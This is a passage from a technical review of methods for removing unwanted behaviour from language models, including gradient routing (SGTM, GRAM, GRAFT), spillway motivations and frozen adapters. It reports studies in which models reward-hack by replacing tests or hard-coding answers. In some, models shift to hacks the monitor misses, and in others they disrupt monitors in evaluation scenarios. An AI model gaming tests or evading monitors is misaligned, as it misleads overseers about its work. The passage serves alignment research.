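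The effect is small and came almost entirely from 18 advice questions written for the experiment. It hardly appeared on the eight questions that most studies use. Part of the gap came from excluding incoherent answers, which were more common when the sentence was present. With all answers included, the rates are 1.9% and 3.5%.

An effect of this size can't explain the 22–43% that the coding prompt brought out in diluted models. It could matter for the 0.41% that remained in GPT-4o after benign training, because that figure was compared with an untouched GPT-4o. A better comparison would be a copy trained only on the benign data and tested with the same coding prompt. The accident also means that a Qwen test labeled "no system prompt" may include a prompt that the model saw throughout training.

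### When a hidden behavior is acceptable

How much a conditional behavior matters depends largely on how often real prompts contain the cue. If a share q of prompts contain it, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

q·m + (1 − q)·d

where m is the rate with the cue and d is the rate without it. Take the GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, with m at 22.3% and d below 0.4%. If one prompt in a hundred resembles a coding task, cued prompts add about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. In a coding assistant nearly every prompt does, and the overall rate approaches 22%. The test questions are chosen to bring out misalignment, so real rates would be lower, but the same model could be tolerable in one product and unacceptable in the other.

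Accidental cues are a realistic problem. Dubiński and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiments, safety training on chat removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent. A test suite made only of chat questions would have missed this remaining misalignment, even though such models are commonly used as agents.

Dilution is the worst case because the developer may not know that the harmful data exists, and so may not know which cues to test. It is also the most likely case, since large training sets mix data from many sources. With deliberate redirection, the developer knows the cue and can seal it and test prompts that resemble it.

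The risk also depends on the kind of cue. An instruction to be malicious is fairly safe if the original model already obeys it, because the training then gives an attacker little that is new. However, the insecure-code experiments show that harmless prompts can also become triggers. A neutral sentence is a poor choice for a model that will be released. A detachable adapter looks safer than either, because tests of plain inoculation adapters found no new text triggers. With any of these cues, a hidden behavior is a liability to the extent that ordinary users can trigger something they could not trigger in the original model, so the useful test is to compare the two models on the same prompts.

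## Gradient routing: giving unwanted behavior its own parameters

An inoculation prompt, a steering vector or a frozen adapter changes how well the model fits the harmful data, but gradient descent still determines which weights change. In case (d) of the two-weight model, the developer chooses those weights directly. Gradient routing does this in real networks by masking gradients so that chosen data updates only chosen parameters, which the developer can delete after training.

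### Separate weights for separate tasks

Continual learning researchers had already tried giving each task its own weights. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. They set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrained the remaining weights and then froze them. They then trained the freed weights to recognize bird species, car models and flowers, pruning and freezing again after each task. The network could use the frozen weights for later tasks, but training on those tasks couldn't change them.

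Pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 29.3% or 30.9%, depending on how many weights were removed, and training on new tasks didn't raise it further. With 75% pruning, the error on cars was 15.8%, versus 14.0% for a separate network and 56.4% for a network with only its final layer retrained. So freezing weights can completely protect old behavior from new training while still letting the network learn new tasks.

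But someone has to specify which task an image belongs to so that the network uses the right weights. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such methods often assume the task is known, and that inferring it has proved difficult. This is less of a problem for a developer who wants to remove harmful behavior, because the same weights should be off for every user.

Context-dependent gating switches off most of a network's units for each task and leaves a different, mostly non-overlapping set on. Weights that several tasks share still need other protection. In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization* (2018), gating alone only partly prevented forgetting over 100 tasks, but networks learned all 100 with little forgetting when training also stabilized the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Theories of synaptic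 memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) likewise reports that gating does poorly alone but well in combination.

Gating relies on a simple fact about gradients. Suppose a layer computes

h = C(x) + m·E(x)

where C is the core of the layer, E is a module, and m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient for every weight in E contains the factor m, so a module that is off for an input receives exactly zero gradient from it. This is also why v never changes in case (a). Unlike the first-order rule, it doesn't depend on small steps, although momentum or weight decay can still move the module's weights unless the optimizer skips them.

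This protects the module but not the model's default behavior. The core is active on every input, so training on harmful data will change it unless the developer also masks the core's gradient.

Mixture-of-experts models already activate only a few of their modules, called experts, for each token. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* that languages with a lot of training data tend to use different experts from languages with little. Training selected experts on one language largely preserved performance in the other languages, but so did training randomly chosen experts.

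### Routing with incomplete labels

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the whole network on when it computes an output and apply the mask only when gradients flow backward. At chosen points in the network, the program multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the example, usually 0 or 1. To remove a capability from a language model, they use three steps:

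1. **Expand:** add new neurons to some layers.
2. **Route:** train the model from scratch, and on tokens labeled as unwanted, reduce or reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers.
3. **Ablate:** delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on harmless data to repair the damage.

A developer with labels could filter out the unwanted data instead, but filtering works badly when the labels are incomplete, because the model learns from every example the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted stories were the 20% that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing made the model worse at forest stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when more data was routed. With complete labels,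 filtering was the most robust to retraining.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. Training on labeled examples first creates features in the new neurons that are useful for related data. These features then help the model predict unlabeled examples, which reduces the error on them, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

In another experiment, the researchers routed the gradients for the single token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activations. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with this dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had never routed. Absorption did not appear in DEMix, an older design that uses either the wanted or the unwanted module on each example, never both. This fits the explanation, because a module that is off during an unlabeled example can't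 reduce the error on it.

The two-weight model shows why routing can beat filtering even without new features. Suppose the removable weight v is on for all harmful examples and a fraction p of them have labels. Labeled examples update only v, while unlabeled ones update both weights equally. Training then ends at

w = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

If all the examples are labeled, w stays at 0, as in case (d). If none are, w ends at ½, as in case (b), and if half are, it ends at ⅓. Filtering out the labeled half and training on the rest without v would move w to 1.

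However, deletion can also damage unrelated abilities. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the target neurons raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on biology text. The damage looked selective only after 32 steps of repair and retraining on two biology texts, when the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on biology text.

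### SGTM

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the unwanted data. The earlier experiments masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbs gradients elsewhere in the network and lets some of the protected weights (those outside the reserved set) change. SGTM instead computes all gradients normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero.

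| Training data | Reserved weights during prediction | Reserved weights updated | Other weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled unwanted | on | yes | no |
| Unlabeled | on | yes | yes |
| Labeled wanted | off | no | yes |

The last row prepares the model for deletion by training it to work without the reserved weights.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted capability. When 1% of the Spanish data had no label, the model trained with SGTM was worse at Spanish, at any given level of English, than a model trained on data from a filter that missed the same 1%. But its final English ability was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

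They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights that remained after deletion, by comparing the SGTM model with ordinary models trained on all the English data and varying amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish data (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the SGTM model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. By this definition, leakage under filtering is always 100%, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

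Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabeled. These figures may be too low, because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it retains some information about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in the leakage measurements. Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English, whereas bad advice can share nearly all its vocabulary with good advice.

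In a harder test on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They routed every article that Wikipedia's classifier labeled as biology, but other articles also contained some biology. At the same level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than two filters did, including a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

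They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM's resistance may come partly from its being a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak filtered model whose training had stopped early, the two recovered at about the same pace in the later stages. Even so, SGTM is much closer to a model that never learned biology than to one that suppresses it.

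The researchers looked for absorption by measuring the size of the gradients relative to the weights they would change. Without masking, Spanish examples produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English examples did. Both languages produced gradients of fairly similar size in the other weights, so size alone can't explain the low leakage. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows what happens once the separation exists but doesn't show how missing labels affect the way it forms.

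### GRAM

SGTM reserves parameters for one kind of unwanted data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several kinds with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). This method adds a small module to each layer for each subject that could be misused. A company could then leave the virology modules on for a vetted laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

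When the model trains on virology, both the core and the virology module are on. Training always updates the module but updates the core only part of the time. On general text, training always updates the core and sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

GRAM separates the subjects better or worse depending on how often specialized data updates the core. Roland and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories, using a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.7 means the model does as well as an ordinary model did after 70% of its training.

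| Specialized data updates the core | General stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Complete masking gives the best separation but prevents the core from learning useful things from the specialized data. Roland and colleagues recommend updating the core on 30–50% of the specialized batches.

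They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. To test whether fine-tuning could restore the deleted subjects, they retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each one, roughly 1.3% of the original training data for that subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. An attacker with much more data could recover more, as they could with filtering.

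The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between keeping and deleting a subject widened with size. But the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note in their summary that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. There was only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

With complete labels, LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model worked about as well as GRAM. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM switched on and updated every module for each unlabeled batch, while the other methods treated unlabeled data as general text. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but did not test this directly.

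According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no Claude model uses GRAM. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both SGTM and GRAM remove knowledge acquired during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Dealing with bad habits learned during fine-tuning requires a method that works on an already trained model.

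### How GRAFT routes a bad habit

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT). The method targets reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way the developer did not intend. It is meant for cases where the developer's monitor detects some hacks but consistently misses others.

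Lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags a hack gives the model a reason to switch to hacks the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same problem in a simple grid game, where an agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the game checked which square it had reached and to seek nearby ghosts when the game did not check. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update.

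Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two small groups of extra neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter is for behavior the developer wants to keep, and the forget adapter is for behavior to delete. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task.

| Trajectory | Adapters on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | both | normal | normal |
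| Main task, flagged as a hack | both | none | doubled |
| Anchor task | retain only | normal | none |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor updates prepare the model for this deletion by training it with only the retain adapter active. Ideally, the anchor task resembles the main task but offers no opportunity to hack.

Unflagged trajectories update both adapters because some may be hacks that the monitor missed. If they updated only the retain adapter, everything the model learned from those hacks would go there. But updating both also puts part of what the model learns from honest solutions in the adapter that the developer will delete.

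The doubled update keeps the monitor from accidentally becoming part of the reward. A flagged trajectory updates one adapter instead of two, so without doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and training would indirectly favor avoiding detection.

Comparing answers to the same prompt creates a similar problem. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so the success scores +0.25 and the failure −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from the two honest answers, whose scores add up to −0.5, so training would on balance push it away from its own answers. GRAFT leaves the flagged answers out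 of the average, so the honest answers score +0.5 and −0.5. It then divides all scores by the spread of rewards in the group, as GRPO normally does.

GRAFT also changes how the optimizer works. Adam rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel much of the effect of doubling or removing gradients, so GRAFT calculates this size from the gradients as they would have been without routing.

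Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviors less well than extra neurons did. The changes from two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix are added together. If both adapters could make any change to the matrix, unflagged trajectories would update them identically, so they would tend to learn the same things. In GRAM, however, replacing the extra neurons with LoRA made little difference.

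### Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic game

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had to return its solution and the code that tested it. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or changing the problem. The monitor detected only tests that always passed.

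Before this training, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts and solved about 60% of problems in a clean version of the game where it could not cheat. Ward and colleagues compared the following methods:

- **No defense.** The model replaced the test on most attempts. Two of three runs collapsed, and performance on the clean game fell far below its starting level.
- **Reward penalty.** The model never used the test replacement that the monitor could detect, but it removed the number rule on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.
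- **Inoculation prompting and preventative steering.** Both reduced cheating without eliminating it, and the models solved fewer clean problems than with GRAFT.
- **Both adapters without routing.** All main-task trajectories updated both adapters, and the researchers deleted the forget adapter as usual. The model solved as many clean problems as with GRAFT but cheated on about 22% of attempts.
- **GRAFT.** With both adapters on, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, it cheated on 1.6%, less than before training. It solved 79% of clean problems.

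The comparison without routing matters most because it uses the same adapters, anchor task and deletion as GRAFT. It shows that adding weights and deleting some of them is not enough. Training without routing corresponds to case (b) in the two-weight model.

Extra training on the anchor task, a set of ordinary programming problems, doesn't explain GRAFT's success. Several of the other methods lacked this training, but GRAFT still solved 78% of clean problems and cheated on 0.4% of attempts without anchor updates.

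The comparison with inoculation is less fair. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT but trained the inoculated models at the rate chosen for undefended training, which was three times GRAFT's. This could explain some of inoculation's weaker performance.

GRAFT also lost its advantage over inoculation in a second version of the game, where half of the prompts said that the test was read-only and the program ignored any changes to it. With the same settings as before, inoculation matched GRAFT on cheating, and all the methods solved about the same number of clean problems. Even a model that cheats at every opportunity has to solve the read-only problems honestly, so it keeps learning the intended skill. GRAFT's advantage in the original version may therefore depend partly on every prompt offering a chance to cheat.

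These tests would probably have exposed a simple hidden trigger, because Ward and colleagues measured cheating on prompts like those in the flawed training data. The forget adapter had also learned more than how to cheat at Countdown, the arithmetic game. On programming problems with a similar format, the model cheated on 39.6% of attempts with both adapters on, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, which was impossible in Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, compared with 11.5% in the original model. But in four of five versions with less similar prompts, the forget adapter had little effect on cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3–7 points.

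### Smaller and larger models

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to its answers about the colors of objects. The monitor detected every word except "indeed". With a reward penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time.

GRAFT produced the least hacking of any method across the six environments and still improved on the starting model's task performance. Ward and colleagues ran the anchor updates in the same environments, with a penalty for flagged answers. This exposed the retain adapter to the monitor's judgments, though much less than an ordinary penalty would. Anchoring mattered more here than in Countdown. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting level in a third.

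Ward and colleagues then weakened the monitor so that it flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could detect. GRAFT still led to less hacking than the penalty at every level, but the model often did worse at the intended task.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks. They labeled a random 20% of the hacks and left the rest unlabeled among the honest recordings. Labeled hacks updated only the forget adapter, while nearly all other examples updated both adapters. A random 1% of the unlabeled data served as the anchor, so the anchor examples also included some hacks.

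The evaluation used 99 new tasks, run both normally and with a prompt that explicitly asked for a hack. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model and a model trained only on honest recordings each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and the version without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Without the prompt, the results were less clear. Almost every method led to hacking on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

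Surprisingly, GRAFT resisted the prompt better than training on honest data alone. The retain adapter may have learned to offset a push toward hacking from the forget adapter. If so, it would keep pushing away from hacking after the developer deletes the forget adapter, an overshoot that also occurs in preventative steering. Ward and colleagues note that such a model may be ignoring a legitimate instruction, so the extra resistance is not always desirable.

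### Why undetected hacks might stay out

GRAFT is designed so that flagged hacks don't update the retain adapter. Unflagged hacks still update both adapters, but Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retain adapter might learn little from them.

A model that already earns full reward from hacks the monitor detects gains little by trying others, so it explores less. This seems to have happened in Countdown, where the undetectable hacks never became common. Less exploration can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B, whose training examples were fixed in advance, or for the simple environments where the model produced undetectable hacks throughout training.

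**Inoculation.** The forget adapter may make undetected hacks more likely as well, which leaves less error for the retain adapter to correct. GRAFT would then work like an inoculation adapter that learns during fine-tuning instead of beforehand. But GRAFT did better than a fixed inoculation adapter in the Qwen3-32B experiment, which suggests inoculation is not the whole explanation.

**Absorption.** The forget adapter may also take a larger share of each update because it already contains features related to hacking.

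Inoculation makes the whole update smaller, whereas absorption changes how the adapters divide it. The two-weight model includes only inoculation, because an unlabeled example always moves w and v equally. We can add absorption by replacing v with the product of two weights, a·b, as in a module with two layers. The gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the other one, so the module responds more strongly once it has learned something. If a and b are equal, the module accounts for

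2v/(1 + 2v)

of the change in the prediction. This share is about 17% when v = 0.1 and 62% when v = 0.8. Over the same range, if w is still 0, the remaining error falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Both effects therefore protect w, and measuring only the final behavior would not separate them.

Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not differ between the two adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues found in SGTM. The forget adapter's tendency to hack in other programming environments is compatible with both inoculation and absorption.

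If the Countdown results were mostly due to less exploration, that experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model produces many undetected hacks. The Qwen3-32B model trained on many unlabeled hacks, but they were a random sample of the same kind as the labeled ones. A real monitor is more likely to miss particular kinds of hack. The best evidence about that kind of failure therefore comes from some of the simple environments and a model with only 135 million parameters.

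### Where routing fails

GRAFT can fail when what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In one simple environment, the model earned extra reward for inserting words such as "indeed" into its answers to addition problems. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor could detect, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. In two other environments, GRAFT was mostly robust to such a swap. A developer can't easily check for this failure, because they would need examples of the hacks that the monitor misses.

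The model can also hack so consistently that it never produces the behavior the developer wants to keep. In one version of a sorting task, copying the list unchanged earned reward on some prompts. The model had no clear sign of which prompts these were, so it copied every list and never learned to sort. GRAFT can't correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A reward penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

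Even when the model learns the task, some of the skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Ward and colleagues often found worse task performance with GRAFT than with a reward penalty. More anchor training could reduce this loss, but a suitable task without opportunities to hack may be hard to find. Roland and colleagues describe a more basic limit for any method of this kind, which is that there may be no clean way to delete only the unwanted capability if it overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

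The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, whereas a company would be more likely to use a language model. Ward and colleagues also chose environments in which reward penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT. A developer with several monitors could use the most reliable ones to change the reward and the others only for routing. This would discourage easily detected hacks without giving the model an incentive to exploit the weaker monitors.

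## Training the alternative behavior before the harmful data arrives

GRAFT, inoculation prompting and preventative steering all require the developer to intervene while the model trains on flawed data. A developer could instead train in an alternative behavior beforehand, for the later training to strengthen. In the two-weight model, this preparation gives no protection if the cue is absent from the harmful data (case (a)). The experiments below differ in whether they kept a cue, and some used kinds of preparation that the two-weight model doesn't cover.

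### Spillway motivations

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning with flawed rewards. The AI safety organization assumes that such training will reward some hacking, and tries to choose which motive the hacking strengthens. Without preparation, it could strengthen a dangerous motive, such as a desire for power. The proposal is to give the model a safer motive first, a wish to score well on the current task by whatever criteria the developer states. This motive is named after a dam's spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the dam.

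The proposal has three steps:

1. Before reinforcement learning, teach the model to want a high task score, for example with synthetic documents or sample answers.
2. Run the reinforcement learning. When a flawed test rewards cheating, the wish for score already accounts for the cheating, so training should strengthen that wish and leave other motives alone.
3. In deployment, tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Redwood calls this satiation.

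Suppose the model can't get a script to pass its tests. During training, it might end the program before the tests run, because that earns full marks. In deployment it already has full marks, so it gains nothing by cheating. It can try to fix the script and say so if it fails.

The idea of satiation comes from *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, also by Redwood. Satiation is meant for work that people can't check, such as alignment research, where a reward-seeking model might get reward without doing the work well. To succeed, it needs a model that believes what developers say about scores and cares only about the current task, since a wish for lasting influence would be hard to satisfy.

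Redwood sees the spillway as a second layer of defense behind inoculation prompting. If an inoculation prompt always recommends hacking, training doesn't reward the model for paying attention to it, so long training may produce a model that hacks with or without the prompt. Hacking would then still be associated with other misbehavior, and Redwood hopes that training the spillway beforehand can replace those associations.

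The proposal could fail in three ways. A model may learn hacks as reflexes, such as always ending the program early, and satiation won't stop a habit that no longer depends on wanting a score. The desire for a score may also displace the model's good motives, because a model that only wants a score would behave well in safety training just to earn it. Even if good motives survive, skills and effort learned in pursuit of a score may disappear once the model is satiated. In the two-weight model, the proposal works only if the hacking ends up in v and everything useful ends up in w.

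### The first test

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) tested the proposal on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 20 million tokens of text. About a quarter of this text described PRISM-4, a fictional AI system whose drive for score works like hunger, and 0.7% described two reward hacks. The rest was ordinary web text.

The warm start then used 200 coding problems with faulty tests. The system prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4 and unsatiated. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the sample answers, in which the assistant reasoned about its desire for a score and then hard-coded the expected outputs.

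The reinforcement learning used 93 other coding problems. One test in each had an off-by-one error, so a correct solution earned no reward. The prompt listed all the tests, so the model could hard-code the answers instead. The system prompt still described the model as unsatiated. The researchers then tested the model on held-out problems with a prompt that described it as satiated. They also trained unprepared models with inoculation prompts.

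| Preparation | Prompt during reinforcement learning | Reward hacking at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and warm start | PRISM-4, unsatiated | about 10% |
| Documents only | PRISM-4, unsatiated | about 100% |
| None | best general request to hack | about 50% |
| None | request to hard-code the answers | about 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the inoculated models had no training before the reinforcement learning. The most specific inoculation prompt still did best, but a developer must know the exact hack to write it. The warm start has the same problem, because it showed the model the hack that the reinforcement learning would reward.

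After the warm start, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when told it was unsatiated, and almost never when told it was satiated. The researchers suggest that the model therefore had less left to learn from reinforcement learning. This head start, which corresponds to v starting at 0.4 in the two-weight model, can't be the whole explanation. With documents alone, everything the model learned leaked to the satiated prompt. If the remaining 60% had leaked in the same way after the warm start, the model would have hacked about 60% of the time at test time, not 10%. So the model probably also learned from the warm start to treat the two prompts as different contexts.

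The drop in hacking to 10% could come from simple conditioning rather than a desire for a high score, because the model learned to hack under one system prompt and the researchers tested it under another. Readers of the spillway results asked for a control like the one Riché and Warncke recommend, with unrelated system prompts in training and testing. If hacking fell to 10% there too, PRISM-4 and its desire for a high score would have contributed nothing to the drop. The readers also suggested testing prompts that differ from the training prompt by only a few words, and trying a warm start without the documents.

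The model may not have learned the intended motive. When unsatiated, it hacked simple problems whose tests were correct, although an honest solution would have earned the same score. The warm start's unsatiated examples showed only hacking, so the model may have simply learned to hack whenever it is unsatiated.

The preparation may also have helped cause the problem it was meant to contain. With an ordinary system prompt, an unprepared Llama didn't learn to hack in this environment even after many training steps. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding the documents about hacks made the prepared model start hacking sooner. Because every task was faulty, the training taught nothing useful, and the researchers point out that it would have been best not to train at all. They measured only hacking, so the results don't show whether a spillway prevents emergent misalignment.

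### Documents that made things worse

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did measure emergent misalignment, also on Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know whether training on documents beforehand could replace an inoculation prompt, so that the developer would not need to control the later training.

About 56,000 generated documents, totaling 200 million tokens, presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. One is an invented magazine feature about AI safety researchers who came to welcome reward hacking. After training on these documents mixed with ordinary text, the model showed the intended attitude in every behavioral test. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacked solutions.

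Jose and Stastny then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. They scored each model's misalignment by averaging ten measures, eight from automated audits and two from scenarios in which the model could disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. In models without the documents, learning to hack raised misalignment, but an inoculation prompt during training prevented the rise. Inoculation prompting succeeded more clearly here than in the work of Golechha and colleagues.

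The documents had the opposite effect. Every run that started from a model trained on them ended with a higher misalignment score (0.37–0.55) than any run that used neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt (0.25–0.36). One inoculation prompt that worked without the documents also became unreliable with them, even though it repeated their message.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were meant to break the model's association between hacking and misalignment, strengthened it instead. Two other effects may have contributed. The documents made the model more willing to disrupt the monitor before any reinforcement learning, although the main result held without that scenario. The prepared models also began hacking sooner, so they spent more of their training being rewarded for it.

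In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models trained on them did adopt those stances after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but have unpredictable effects when they contradict an existing one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that training on documents first can steer the effects of fine-tuning. Two of their models had different values after identical alignment fine-tuning because each had first been trained on documents about a different specification of how it should behave.

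Documents might install the spillway's wish for task score, since that is a fairly new association. But Redwood also wants the preparation to break the link between hacking and worse motives, and Jose and Stastny's documents failed to do that. A developer couldn't detect this failure by questioning the prepared model, because the models in both experiments seemed to accept the documents.

### Training under a frozen adapter

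A small set of experiments from July 2026 used a frozen adapter to put the model into a state it might enter later and trained it in that state, instead of describing the state in documents.

To tie a new behavior to a state, the procedure is:

1. Train an adapter that puts the model into the state, such as writing in capitals or being misaligned, and freeze it.
2. Attach the adapter and train the model's own weights to show the new behavior, here a love of owls.
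3. Detach the adapter and train the same weights to answer normally.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3, then discard the adapter.

Unlike a security vector, this adapter is gone before the harmful training starts, so whoever runs that training doesn't have to cooperate.

The first experiment linked owls to capital letters in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After the researcher discarded the adapter, four other ways of producing capitals also made the owls appear: starting the model's answer in capitals, adding a steering vector, giving six examples, and training a fresh adapter. Instructing the model to write in capitals did not. The instruction may leave the model in its ordinary assistant character, while the other methods may recreate something closer to the state the adapter produced.

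The second experiment tied a preference for owls to the state that an adapter trained on bad financial advice produced in Qwen2.5 7B. When the researcher later trained a fresh adapter on the same kind of advice, the model named the owl as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time. With fresh adapters trained on two other harmful datasets, the rates were 64.2% and 74.2% and varied more. The preference was therefore tied at least partly to a general misaligned state, not just to finance.

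A developer can therefore choose in advance a behavior that will appear when someone else's harmful training succeeds, and the next section covers how this can be used against attackers. But loving owls doesn't redirect any harm. It doesn't help a model predict bad financial advice, so the error and the gradient on that data don't change, and the model still becomes misaligned while also coming to love owls.

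A related procedure is meant to stop the harm from spreading. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a fresh adapter on bad medical advice and froze it, then trained the underlying Qwen2.5 7B to behave like the original model on unrelated prompts, both with and without the adapter. This second step used a KL loss on answers the model had written itself. For each dataset, the table shows how often the model was misaligned with a fresh adapter trained on that data, before and after the five rounds.

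| Harmful data | Broad, before | Broad, after | Narrow, before | Narrow, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more on all three datasets, although the preparation used only medical advice. The model still learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, so the preparation can't have worked just by making the model harder to train. The result is consistent with case (a) because the procedure adds no separate weight for the harm. It changes the shared weights so that a harmful update affects unrelated prompts less, which in the first-order rule means the harmful and default gradients overlap less.

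Jose and Stastny's documents failed to break an association of this kind, while the frozen adapter at least weakened one, perhaps because the adapter recreates the misaligned state and a document only describes it. The evidence comes from one small model and one type of attack. A control with the same KL training but no adapter would show whether the adapter matters, since extra practice at behaving normally might also help. The method would also do little for a developer who wants to prevent the bad advice itself, not just its spread.

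### Training a character first

If harmful training replaces the assistant's character with a worse one, a developer might try to make the existing character harder to replace. *Context Awareness* (2026) tested this on eleven models, each trained to have a particular character, such as a humorous, loving, sarcastic or malicious one. For each character, a pipeline turned a list of traits into preferences between answers to varied questions, then trained the model on texts in which it reflected on itself.

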